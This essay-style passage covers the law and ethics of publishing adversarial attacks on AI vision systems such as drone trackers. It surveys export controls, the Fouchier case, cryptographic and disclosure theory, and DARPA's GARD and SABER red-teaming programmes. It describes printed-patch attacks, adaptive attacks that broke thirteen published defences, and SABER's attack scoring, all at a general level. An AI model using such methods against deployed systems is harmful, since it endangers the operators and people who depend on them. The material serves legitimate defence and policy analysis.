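Section 8 of the UK's *Export Control Act 2002* bars ministers from making export rules that restrict ordinary scientific communication, or the release of information to the public, unless the restriction is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)". This protection is limited because the minister decides what is necessary when making the rule, and the section does not require anyone to reconsider the question for a particular manuscript.

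The UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research* states that the controls are not meant to vet scientific papers. But it requires a licence to send controlled research abroad for peer review, because the research is not yet public. Once the research is published, the licence is no longer required.

HEECA's *When are items "decontrolled"?* (2022), from the British universities' export control association, confirms that an intention to publish is not enough to decontrol an item. Imperial College London warns its researchers that publishing controlled material to get round export controls might be a crime. So although Britain has no general offence like section 14A, researchers would be unwise to assume they can lawfully avoid the licence by posting a manuscript on a public website before sending it to anyone.

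Military work has less protection than dual-use work. Under British guidance, military-listed technology is by definition for a specific application, so it can never count as basic scientific research. Someone who has made a pattern specifically to defeat military trackers therefore cannot use the basic-research exemption.

Britain has looser rules than the United States or Australia on sharing controlled research with foreigners inside the country. A professor in Leeds can show controlled data to a Chinese doctoral student there without an export licence, because British law does not count a transfer within the country as an export. Some foreign students need separate government clearance to study sensitive subjects. The student would need a licence to take the data home to China on a laptop, and exporting without a required licence can bring up to ten years in prison.

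The Official Secrets Act 1989 separately makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to make damaging, unauthorised disclosures of defence information, and it can also apply to people who receive leaked information. It does not ordinarily cover what outsiders learn from testing their own drones.

Britain also has a voluntary system for the press, the Defence and Security Media Advisory notices. A committee of officials and media representatives issues standing notices, one of which covers weapon systems and equipment, and asks editors to seek advice before publishing sensitive details. An editor who has learned that the army's scout drone loses track of trucks at a certain height might be asked to leave out the height. The editor can refuse, which is not itself an offence. Following the advice doesn't give immunity either, since the committee's secretary can't authorise a disclosure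 that the Official Secrets Act forbids. The notices are aimed at news organisations, so most researchers will deal with them only if a journalist picks up their work.

### The European Union and the Fouchier case

The EU's dual-use regulation, which applies directly in every member state, controls exports of listed dual-use technology from the EU, including by email. It exempts public-domain information and basic scientific research. Member states control military technology under their own laws, which they base on the Council of the European Union's *Common Military List of the European Union* (2025), updated in February 2026. The rules for a finding about a military drone may therefore differ somewhat between Ireland and the Netherlands.

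The best-known dispute over whether these rules apply to scientific papers involved Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. He had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended withholding key details of his study and a similar one from publication. The Dutch government then told him he needed an export licence under the dual-use regulation before sending his paper to the journal *Science*. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* described a Dutch newspaper report that the responsible minister, Henk Bleker, thought the government could prevent publication by refusing the licence.

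Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. The paper appeared that June, according to *Improving biosecurity* (2013), a report by the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW). If he had published without a licence, he could have faced up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

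Fouchier's employer went to court over the principle and lost in September 2013. Fouchier had argued that his work was basic research and that his methods were already well known. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. It also held that exemptions should be read strictly and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

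In 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled that ruling because the lower court should not have heard the case. The government had granted the licence, so there was nothing left to dispute. The appeal court did not decide whether a scientist needs a licence to publish, but the Dutch government took the outcome as support for its approach.

The 2013 reasoning could also count against attack research, because a paper that sets out to make trackers fail has a practical goal about as clear as Fouchier's. The ruling no longer stands, but Dutch officials will probably argue the same way, at least where the technology is on a control list. Much attack research falls outside those lists. The regulation controls technology needed to develop, produce or use a listed product, and a method for confusing a cheap consumer drone usually isn't needed for any of those purposes.

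### Reporting duties in the EU

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They must also submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says in its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) that organisations supporting open-source software must report too, to the extent that they help develop the product.

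A researcher's own demonstration does not trigger this duty. TechTarget reported that makers do not have to report routine bugs or flaws they patch before anyone exploits them. If a university team tells the Plover's maker about the printed sheet, the maker can start work on a fix without notifying anyone. If thieves then use the sheet to blind a security company's drones, the maker must report it within 24 hours of finding out. The team has no reporting duty in either case and can still publish.

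The Act excludes products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, so the reporting duty covers the Plover but not a purpose-built military drone. An unmodified Plover remains covered when an army buys it. If soldiers discover a flaw when an enemy exploits it, the maker may have to report the flaw through the civilian system after learning of it. If the army commissions its own version, the duty does not cover that version, even if it has an identical tracker with the same learned weakness.

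### China

China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* (2021) require providers of software or connected hardware to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The EU's reporting rule also gives authorities early warning, but only of flaws that attackers are already using. A government that knows of a flaw can share it with the vendor for repair or keep it for its own operations, according to *Cyber Disarmament* (2026), a paper on vulnerability disclosure as state policy.

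The Chinese regulations also limit what people who find flaws may publish. In general, they may not release details before the provider has a fix unless they reach an agreement with the provider and report to the authorities. They may not publish tools made specifically to exploit a flaw. They also may not give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's provider. So a Chinese academic could warn a foreign drone maker but could not share the same unpublished finding with a British co-author.

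Lawmakers wrote these rules for ordinary software flaws, and it is unclear how they apply to a weakness that a model acquires in training. If they do apply, the requirement to wait for a fix is a serious obstacle to publication, because retraining may never fully remove the weakness.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026). As in Britain, this raises a difficulty for manuscripts on their way to a foreign journal, which are not yet public. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until the final list takes effect.

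### Publication and transfer side by side

| Rule | Publication itself | Transfer to particular people |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 14A | Approval needed for military-listed technology | Not covered |
| Australia, prohibition notices | Minister can ban publication of any listed technology | Separate notices can ban a supply |
| Australia, supply offences | Not covered | Permit needed, with AUKUS and other exemptions |
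| UK export controls | No general approval, but publishing to evade the controls is risky | Licence needed to send controlled work abroad |
| UK Official Secrets Act | Damaging disclosures by officials, contractors and some recipients of leaks | Same |
| UK media notices | Voluntary requests to editors | Not covered |
| EU dual-use regulation | Not directly, though the Dutch government applied it to a journal submission | Licence needed to send listed technology out of the EU |
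| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Not covered | Makers must report exploited flaws to authorities |
| China, 2021 regulations | Limits on early release and on attack tools | Undisclosed flaws may go abroad only to the provider |
| China, draft AI controls | Already public technology exempt | Controls on exports of listed technology |

### One paper with authors in Australia, Britain and the Netherlands

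Suppose three academics in Melbourne, Leeds and Delft co-write the paper about printed sheets. Each is a citizen of the country where they work. They tested only the Plover 2, and none of them has signed anything that restricts publication. The drone and its tracker are civilian, and the method is not technology for building or using a listed product. The academics can therefore exchange drafts, warn the maker and publish the paper and code without an export licence in any of the three countries.

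Then the Delft author suggests a second experiment, with a sheet designed specifically to hide army trucks from military drones. To be safe, the authors assume that the sheet is a listed military countermeasure and that the code for designing it is controlled too. The controls would then affect them as soon as they share a folder, long before they publish.

The Melbourne author may be able to send the text abroad as fundamental research, but the code is software, which that exemption does not cover. Sending the code to Leeds may qualify for the AUKUS exception if she has registered with the regulator and the code is not on an excluded list. Sending it to Delft requires a permit. The Netherlands is on Australia's list of favoured countries, but Defence Export Controls' *Compliance* (2026) states that the general exception for those countries does not cover supplies sent out of Australia. The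 regulator says it usually decides simple applications within 15 days and complex ones within 45.

The Leeds author can't call the work basic research, so he needs a licence to send his part to Delft or to a foreign journal. A general licence for AUKUS partners may cover what he sends to Melbourne. The Delft author needs to ask the Dutch authorities before sending anything to either colleague. Given the Fouchier case, she should not decide for herself that the work is exempt.

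When the paper is ready, only the Melbourne author is subject to a law that specifically regulates publication. She needs approval under section 14A to release the code. Asking the Delft author to upload it instead would be a poor solution, because the Melbourne author would still have helped to publish it.

Whether she needs approval for the text is less certain. Her exemption fails if the research is under a disclosure restriction connected with any foreign country's defence, and the Australian regulator treats control under the American arms export rules as such a restriction. British and Dutch export controls might have the same effect. However, the regulator's guidance describes restrictions as written arrangements that somebody has agreed to, and a foreign statute is not an arrangement of that kind. A careful author would ask the regulator before submission and include the text in the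 application.

The authors could also drop the second experiment, or publish the Plover results first and seek permission for the military work separately. If they keep everything in one paper, they can't publish it until all three governments have given permission.

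## The case for open publication

A researcher who may lawfully publish an attack on a perception system still has to decide whether to do so. Some people argue that methods of attack should normally be public, because engineers build stronger systems when many outsiders try to break them. They take much of their argument from cryptography, and some of them have worked for the Pentagon.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

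In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, which *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives in English. The second rule is that the system must cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this idea as "the enemy knows the system". The third rule is that the key, the secret information that sets the cipher for particular users, must be easy to remember and to change. An army that follows both rules needs to keep only the key secret. If it loses a cipher machine, it can change its keys and keep using the same system.

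The length of the key also gives a measure of a cipher's strength. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit cipher has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A buyer can compare two ciphers by their number of possible keys, as long as nobody knows a faster attack than trying every key.

The principle tells designers to plan as if the enemy knew how the system works. An army can do that and still keep the details secret, so the case for publishing the method needs a second argument, which is that outsiders will find faults the designers missed.

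### The key of a vision model

The model's parameters are the obvious candidate for a key, but a bad one by Kerckhoffs's third rule. An owner can keep them secret, and an attacker needs them for a white-box attack. But every R-7, the army scout drone in the running example, carries the same parameters, so an opponent who recovers one wreck may get the whole fleet's. Changing them means retraining the model, testing it again and loading it onto every aircraft. An opponent may not even need them, since an attack designed on another model sometimes transfers.

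Randomness looks more promising, because the drone could shift or blur each frame by a random amount generated in flight, leaving nothing to steal beforehand. Attackers can respond by designing a pattern that works on average over many random draws. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a standard technique. The army can also hide where the drone will fly and when a person checks the picture. Those secrets are easy to change, but they protect the mission without making the model any less vulnerable.

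Researchers often build defences that don't rely on a secret key. The designers of all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined claimed protection against white-box attacks, in which nothing about the model is secret. That is a harder test than Kerckhoffs set, and the field has no measure like key length for how well a model passes it. Bruce Draper, who ran a large US programme on such defences, wished for one in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast interview *How to secure AI systems*, but said "We don't have that equivalent yet."

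### The 1982 panel

A much older argument for openness concerns military research in general. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) examined how far American research was helping the Soviet Union to arm, and what would be lost by stopping the leaks.

Controls are worth having only if they keep something important from the enemy. The panel accepted that a significant share of the technology reaching the Soviet Union had damaged US security. But nobody showed it a documented case of open scientific communication directly causing a serious loss. The panel was confident that espionage, illegal trade, legal equipment purchases and resale through third parties had done more harm. American controls also could not cut off every source, because the United States had a monopoly on only a fraction of the technology.

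The panel weighed this uncertain benefit against the damage that secrecy does at home. Researchers who cannot read each other's work discover errors later and get less criticism. The best researchers and students may avoid restricted fields, which are likely to be the ones the armed forces need most. The panel cited the transistor, whose developers shared what they knew freely in the early 1950s, and the American electronics industry took a long lead. The panel called its preferred strategy "security by accomplishment", which meant inventing faster than the enemy and accepting that the enemy would read some of the results.

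The panel therefore recommended no restrictions on university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met four conditions at once. Two findings from the running example fare very differently under them:

| Condition | How a family of trackers loses a patterned truck | The height at which the R-7 loses it |
|---|---|---|
| The field moves fast, with little time from science to use | Yes | Yes |
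| It has direct military uses, or is dual-use and involves production techniques | Arguably | Yes |
| The adversary would gain a significant near-term advantage | Disputed | Probably, until the army changes the software |
| Only the United States, or allies with equally secure controls, could supply it | No | Yes, unless the opponent has a wreck |

The fourth condition allows most general attack research to be published. Withholding American work would not keep the general methods from anyone, because researchers in other countries publish in the field too. One of the 2020 study's lead authors worked in Tübingen, Germany. Chinese groups are also active, and *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) cites ARES 2.0, a testing toolkit from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

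Some of the panel's other reasoning fits attack research less well. The panel expected little short-term harm partly because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and cut off from Soviet scientists, so new science reached their weapons slowly. An opponent does not need weapons designers for an attack that only requires printing a sheet. The panel also thought that practical know-how was more dangerous than published principles and that people rarely pass it on in writing, but posted code contains much of that know-how. The panel's case for openness is therefore stronger for a paper that explains a method than for a working attack tool.

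For research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the panel wanted only light controls. An agency could bar citizens of certain countries from working directly on the project. The university would send specified manuscripts to the journal and the agency at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes, but unless it classified the work, the university would make the final decision. The panel also opposed using the export rules to control such research.

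Three years later, the White House adopted the panel's broad conclusion in NSDD-189, its policy on fundamental research. For projects that lack a fundamental-research determination, the Pentagon's current disclosure clause is much stricter than the panel's scheme.

### DARPA's public attack library

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried open publication in machine learning. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which Draper managed, funded research on attacks and defences, mostly at universities, and made all of it public. DARPA (2021) announced a free collection of tools by Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research.

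The centre of the collection is Armory, a testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, which the tester can vary. Armory takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that predates GARD and that IBM developed further under the programme. The APRICOT dataset lets researchers compare results on printed patches and object detectors. Google contributed training material built around "test dummies", defences already known to be broken, so that beginners could practise working out why they fail.

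Draper justified this openness by pointing to cryptographers, who had found that a technology improves when its makers are open to "letting people take a run at things". In the podcast, he also imagined an enemy paralysing a city full of self-driving cars by causing crashes, without attacking a single military target. DARPA could defend such cars only by getting tools to the companies that make them. Software also crosses borders, so he saw little use in securing American code if the Canadian code connected to it had vulnerabilities.

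He described a game of cat and mouse with no permanent cure, in which somebody publishes a new attack, a community of developers works on a defence, and everyone who uses the shared toolkit downloads it. The benefit depends on how fast users can update, so a carmaker that sends software over the air would gain more than an army that must retest a drone before each change.

### What has become of the tools

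DARPA planned to stop funding GARD in 2024, and Draper hoped that an international community would carry on the work. That has happened for ART, one of the two main tools. By March 2026 it contained more than 55 attacks and 30 defences, belonged to the Linux Foundation's AI arm and had been bookmarked by about 5,900 GitHub users, according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. ART also has an ordinary software bug, recorded in Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, that could let an attacker run code on a tester's machine if the tester loads a malicious model file in one part of the library.

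Armory, a testbed that depended on the GARD programme, has attracted much less public interest than the library that had a large company behind it from the start. According to a notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *GARD-Armory*, the original version is only for GARD's own researchers, and everyone else should use a successor. The successor also received government money, as Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* acknowledges contracts from DARPA and the Army. Its developers were still changing the code in July 2025, but it had only 18 stars and 5 forks (copies that other developers make to work on), according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*.

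The Pentagon has built on both ART and Armory. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set up the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to give military testers common tools, initially for image classification and object detection. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists eleven tools, with ART and Armory at the top, and marks five of them as existing open-source software. However, testers needed an email address from the government or an affiliated research centre to get JATIC's current versions. Some later work stayed open. Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million JATIC contract to develop two open-source toolkits further.

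One of JATIC's public tools is HEART, which JATIC's *Introduction to HEART* describes as a selection from ART tailored to defence use. Its lessons include JATIC's *DoD Tutorial*, which follows Amelia, a fictional Pentagon test engineer on a project to improve drones' object recognition. She learns that a sticker might make a model mistake a tank for a civilian car, and sets out to attack her own detector. The exercise uses public aerial photographs and a general-purpose detector, so it teaches readers how to test a drone's vision without revealing anything about a drone in service.

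In July 2026 CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still presented JATIC as a service for military programmes, laboratories, industry and universities. That autumn the Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that it said existing programmes would continue, but it also removed most details of its staff and structure from its website. This makes it harder for outside users of its tools to find out who is responsible for them.

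### Thirteen defences that failed

The 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues best illustrates what open publication can achieve. By then, researchers had learned to distrust defences that their inventors had tested only against old attacks, and they wanted tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Almost no defence papers included such attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. The study tested whether the defences had improved too.

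Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea. For each one, they read the paper, guessed where the inventors' own test might have gone wrong, studied the source code and built a new attack from well-known techniques. All thirteen defences performed worse than their inventors had claimed, and most left the model no more accurate under attack than an undefended one.

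One defence made a network's output change so erratically in response to small changes in the input that gradient-based attacks failed, so the network looked robust in the original tests. But the model still made errors that an attacker could find with another search method. In other papers, researchers tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without considering whether it suited theirs.

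Before submitting the study, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the inventors of all thirteen defences and offered them code or examples to check. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked and the thirteenth did not reply, which makes the result unusually hard to dispute. The study does not estimate how often defences fail, because the researchers picked the thirteen for variety and attacked models directly rather than vehicles outdoors.

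The inventors had tried to break their own defences and expert referees had approved the work, so nobody involved seems to have been careless. The correction came after publication, from outsiders who could get the source code of every defence. If a contractor had sold one of these defences to an army under a non-disclosure agreement, the army might still believe that it works.

An army's own red team could do the same job in secret, but it would still learn how from published papers. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and they concluded that people have to tailor each attack by hand. They blamed the earlier weak tests partly on papers that showed a finished attack without explaining how anyone had found it, so they described their whole process.

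### When there is nothing better to adopt

The comparison with cryptography has a serious weakness. When a cipher is broken, its users can often switch to another that has survived years of attack, so publication does temporary harm but leaves everyone safer. An army that learns its tracker is weak may find that every other tracker is weak too, because no known defence removes the problem. Publication then gives the opponent a method of attack, while the army gains only a better understanding of a problem it can't eliminate. The law scholar Peter Swire's model of disclosure, which belongs to the case for secrecy, also depends on comparing what attackers and defenders gain.

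Supporters of open publication reply that buyers cannot demand robustness nobody has measured. Armies buy much of their AI from commercial suppliers, and Draper summed up their problem in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*: "how do you know if it's safe?" If two firms both promise a tracker that resists printed patterns, public attack methods let the army write a test into the contract instead of having to take the firms' word. It could require the tracker to stay on a truck in, say, 18 of 20 flights.

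If neither tracker passes, the army can still add a thermal camera, have a person confirm each target, or use the drone only where losing a truck matters little, none of which requires a better model. Draper similarly thought regulation could not be sensible until somebody had measured the risks. He noted that a more robust model is usually somewhat less accurate, and a buyer cannot judge that trade-off without figures for both.

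This is a good reply, but it supports only partial openness. Armies can measure in private, and JATIC exists partly so that they can. Public methods matter most to those without their own laboratory, such as a small ally or a police force that buys the same civilian drone. Openly available civilian tools may also help them. *White paper* (2026) proposes adapting an open-source program for testing automatic braking in cars to drone navigation and target identification, but leaves deliberate jamming and spoofing for later. A fixed public test also gives suppliers a reason to prepare for that test alone, a mistake that the inventors of several of the thirteen defences made.

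### Naming a military system

These arguments support publishing methods much more strongly than they support publishing the height from which the R-7 loses a truck. Outsiders can try a published method on their own models, find its limits and correct its claims, but they can't repeat a test on the R-7 without having one. Publishing the result therefore brings little of the scrutiny that exposed weaknesses in the thirteen defences. Only one organisation can change the aircraft, and a researcher can tell it privately, whereas an opponent can use the published height the same day.

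The 1982 panel strongly favored openness but set the same limit. It thought it "clearly important" to keep secret any properties of actual weapons that would help an enemy develop countermeasures.

A classified message can warn the soldiers who rely on the drone, who do not know the height even though an opponent with a wreck may already know it. The case for publishing is stronger if the army has been told and does nothing, because public pressure may then be the only way to get the aircraft changed or withdrawn.

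The Plover 2, the civilian drone in the example, falls in between. Its customers have no classified channel, so only a public warning can reach them, but that warning also helps an opponent if the R-7 uses the same tracker. The panel observed that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, because other governments can invest confidently once they know it works. The same is true of a weakness. An opponent who only suspects that printed sheets can fool the R-7 has to decide whether the experiments are worth the trouble. If a paper names the aircraft, the opponent knows the attack works, even if the paper leaves out the height.

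## The case for secrecy

Supporters of secrecy argue that researchers can tell an army about a flaw privately, whereas publishing it also informs the opponent. Peter Swire developed a general model based on this difference in 2004.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Swire wanted to explain why two groups of experts held opposite beliefs. Computer security specialists had the slogan that there is no security through obscurity, while the military had "loose lips sink ships". According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of his article, the model has two main variables. One is how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would have missed. The other is how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a repair or by warning more of them. Each can be high or low, which gives four cases. The examples in this table come from the running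 example, not from Swire:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | *Public domain:* some trackers can be fooled by printed patterns, as everyone in the field knows | *Open source:* a way of training trackers that makes them harder to fool |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | *Military:* the height below which the R-7 loses a patterned truck | *Information sharing:* the Plover 2 loses a patterned truck |

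Military defenders don't need publicity, because an army knows who its own people are and can warn only them. Its chain of command can then make them act on the warning. If the R-7 fails below a certain height, a general can order every crew to fly higher. Publishing the height would mainly inform the opponent. The Plover, by contrast, has many unconnected owners. Nobody can contact only the friendly ones or order them to install a fix, and Swire thought disclosure did more for defenders under these conditions.

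### First attacks and repeated attacks

How much a disclosure helps attackers depends on what they could find out by themselves. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of his theory, Swire (2001) illustrated this with a pit covered in leaves. The pit works well against the first intruder but badly if intruders come often, can see what happened to the last one, and tell each other where the pit is. The owner can restore some of the surprise by digging new pits between visits.

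In Swire's 2004 article, *L* stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, called the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranked such quantities as high or low without giving them numbers.

Secrecy protects the R-7 much better than it protects packaged software. A hacker can buy many copies of a program, ruin most of them while experimenting, and post the successful method online. Soldiers on the ground see the R-7 only when it flies over, and they can't see the operator's screen. If they put a patterned sheet on their truck and nothing happens, the sheet may have worked, or the drone may have been looking elsewhere, or the operator may have had a more important target. The opponent learns little from each attempt (*L* is low), so they could try sheets for months without knowing whether they help. A paper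 that reports the R-7's failure rate would end that uncertainty.

Swire's draft adds that openness brings no benefit if defenders have already made every repair they can, because publicising the remaining flaw then attracts attackers without improving the defence. He had in mind periods when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent, but much the same applies to a tracker that stays weak after retraining.

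On the Full Disclosure mailing list, one critic rejected the article's comparison between pits and programs. The critic wrote that its analogies with physical security were worthless and that it had not established its idea of "uniqueness", which is how closely each attack resembles the first one. This is a serious objection to applying the model to software, which anyone can copy and test at home, but it matters less for a drone that the opponent can't buy.

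### Commercial parts and many armies

Many military vehicles are less exclusive than that. Suppose the R-7 uses the same tracker as the Plover, which six countries fly. The opponent can buy a Plover, put sheets on a truck in a field and watch the results on the Plover's own screen. The opponent can learn a lot from each trial for little money. CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity* summarised this part of Swire's argument: secrecy does little against an attacker who can probe a system cheaply, and makes more sense when probing is impossible, expensive or pointless.

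The defenders are also harder to reach privately. Six defence ministries, the drone's manufacturer and the company that trained the tracker all need to know, as do the Plover's civilian customers if they are to be protected. Swire doubted that a software company could tell thousands of authorised repairers about a flaw without hackers finding out. He also rejected a classification system for civilian computer security, partly because the government was already slow to complete background checks for security clearances.

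The chain of command has limits too. A general can order crews to fly higher, but not another country's crews, and can make the tracker company retrain its model only if the contract allows it. If the company refuses, publicity might put pressure on it that a private message would not.

Swire anticipated this problem in 2001, when he noted that military computers increasingly used off-the-shelf hardware and software, and that the armed forces would need strategies that work even when outsiders know the components' design and weaknesses. He also advised anyone at war to assume that the enemy knows of every flaw the defender knows of. An army can plan on that assumption and still keep the flaws secret, since the enemy may not know of them.

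Because the tracker is shared, the finding moves from the military case towards the information-sharing case, where publication would help both sides and the best course may be to tell a limited group. But an opponent cannot learn everything about the R-7 by buying a Plover. The army may have changed the software, added a thermal camera or chosen flying heights that avoid the problem. Swire's military argument still applies to those details.

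### SABER's field trials

DARPA made all of GARD's tools public but chose much stricter terms when it moved from laboratory models to vehicles. Its solicitation for the vehicle programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats the success rates from laboratory research as an upper bound. Nobody knew how close an attack in the field would come to that bound.

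SABER has three groups of participants. Contractors develop attack techniques, which one of them combines into a single toolkit. Existing DARPA and government projects supply the vehicles. A government team, which may include national laboratories, plans the trials and carries out the attacks with the contractors' support.

The red team can use printed objects, attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare (here, disturbing sensors with radio, light or other emissions), but every attack must work through the AI. The team may break in and alter the model so that the vehicle steers badly, but may not take over the steering directly. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the surroundings, the sensors and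 the data links.

The programme lasts 24 months:

| Months | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation |
| 5–13 | Trials of a ground vehicle that drives itself across country to a goal |
| 14–22 | Trials of a rotary-wing drone on scouting and strike missions |
| 23–24 | Final documents and handover |

Each exercise includes four trials of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first trial uses only existing techniques and sets a baseline. The ground vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, lidar, radar and satellite navigation, while the drone will probably have only cameras and thermal sensors. A red team may therefore fool one sensor while another still works. Most published attacks have not been tested under this condition.

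The solicitation does not promise the red team passwords, model weights or planted back doors. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the trials will compare several levels of access, including white-box access. If an attack works only with white-box access, the army learns that protecting the model's parameters is worth the expense.

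DARPA planned to begin the programme in early November 2025, with ground trials from March to November 2026 and drone trials starting that December. In January 2026 it described the programme's aims on its public page but gave no results. However, Bastian released a planning diagram that marks eight places where an attacker could interfere with a drone's AI, from the training data to the view in front of the camera. DARPA was evidently content to share this general knowledge about a class of weakness.

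### How SABER scores an attack

The programme measures the red team with one formula:

*R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)*

*P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* is the time and *C* the cost of preparing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The solicitation also counts the time and cost of delivering the attack. The three *θ* values are weights, which add up to one according to Bastian's slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The score *R* rises when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less.

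Suppose that damage has a weight of 0.6, and time and cost have 0.2 each. The ground vehicle normally averages 20 km/h. In the baseline trial, the red team slows it to 16 km/h, so *P* = 16/20 = 0.8. Time and cost both come to 0.5. The score is

*R = 1 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1 / 0.68 ≈ 1.47*

By the last trial, the team has a better method. It slows the vehicle to 12 km/h, so *P* = 0.6, and time and cost fall to 0.3 each:

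*R = 1 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 1 / 0.48 ≈ 2.08*

The score has risen by about 42 per cent. DARPA's targets are increases of 10 per cent over the baseline in the second trial, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth, so this team would just meet the highest target. The vehicle's speed under attack fell by only a quarter between the two trials, and the rest of the improvement came from savings in time and money.

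The weights can change between the ground vehicle and the drone, so scores against the two are not comparable. The slides also confusingly list the drone's mission failure rate as the figure under attack, which, read literally, would lower the red team's score whenever more missions failed. The solicitation's definition, performance with the attack divided by performance without it, makes more sense.

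### Who may take part and who may publish

DARPA runs SABER as a Secret-level programme, although contractors can do some of the work at the unclassified or CUI level. It also declared in advance that the programme is not fundamental research. The solicitation gives two possible reasons, either that fundamental research could not meet the programme's goals or that the work would be likely to reveal "performance characteristics of military systems" or manufacturing technologies critical to defence. Even university subcontractors need DARPA's approval before submitting a paper.

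The programme's classification guide is CUI. DARPA sent it only to eligible organisations that requested it by 31 March 2025, 19 days after the solicitation appeared, and supplied evidence of their network security. An outside researcher studying similar attacks therefore can't look up which of her results SABER would classify. She also hasn't agreed to the programme's terms, so she may be free to publish results that a SABER contractor must withhold.

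The main bidder has to be an American organisation with at least three senior staff who are citizens with Secret clearances. The solicitation excludes non-US individuals, but the FAQ lets permanent residents do some unclassified work. They can't lead the project, see the CUI or attend the trials, which require a Secret clearance. Foreign doctoral students on ordinary visas can't take part, which excludes many of the people who do this kind of research at American universities.

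In his draft, Swire expected government agencies to keep too much secret, because a leak can cause a very large loss while an official who releases something useful gains little from it. An official deciding whether to approve a SABER paper is in the same position, which suggests a reason to watch how DARPA uses its approval power.

### Why a field result is more sensitive than a method

DARPA's programme announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), notes that laboratory findings do not necessarily show how well an attack would work in a real operation. That uncertainty protects an army, because an opponent's planner who reads ten papers on deceiving trackers has to spend months testing the ideas on a vehicle that is hard to obtain, and most of them may fail outdoors.

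Now suppose the planner gets the results table from a trial, showing that nine of the ten methods barely affected the vehicle and that the tenth, prepared cheaply in an hour, halved its speed. The table contains no new method, but it is more useful to the planner than all ten papers. Even the nine failures are useful, because the planner can avoid wasting time on those methods. SABER's formula records damage, time and cost, which anyone choosing a weapon would want to compare.

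Outside scientists would also learn a lot from such a table, especially from the failures, though they could not repeat the trials without the vehicle.

The case for keeping a field result secret holds while the tested version of the tracker is in service. Once the army replaces the tracker, most of the reason for secrecy disappears. Retraining it may leave the weakness in place, so somebody has to repeat the trial before deciding whether to lift the restriction. This is a reason to give each restriction a review date.

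### How harmless facts combine

Sometimes nobody publishes the sensitive fact, but a reader can work it out. The formula *p = fs/d*, which links an object's size and distance to the pixels it covers, is enough in this example. Suppose that three invented documents are public:

- a university paper reports that this family of trackers fails when the printed sheet is at least 50 pixels wide;
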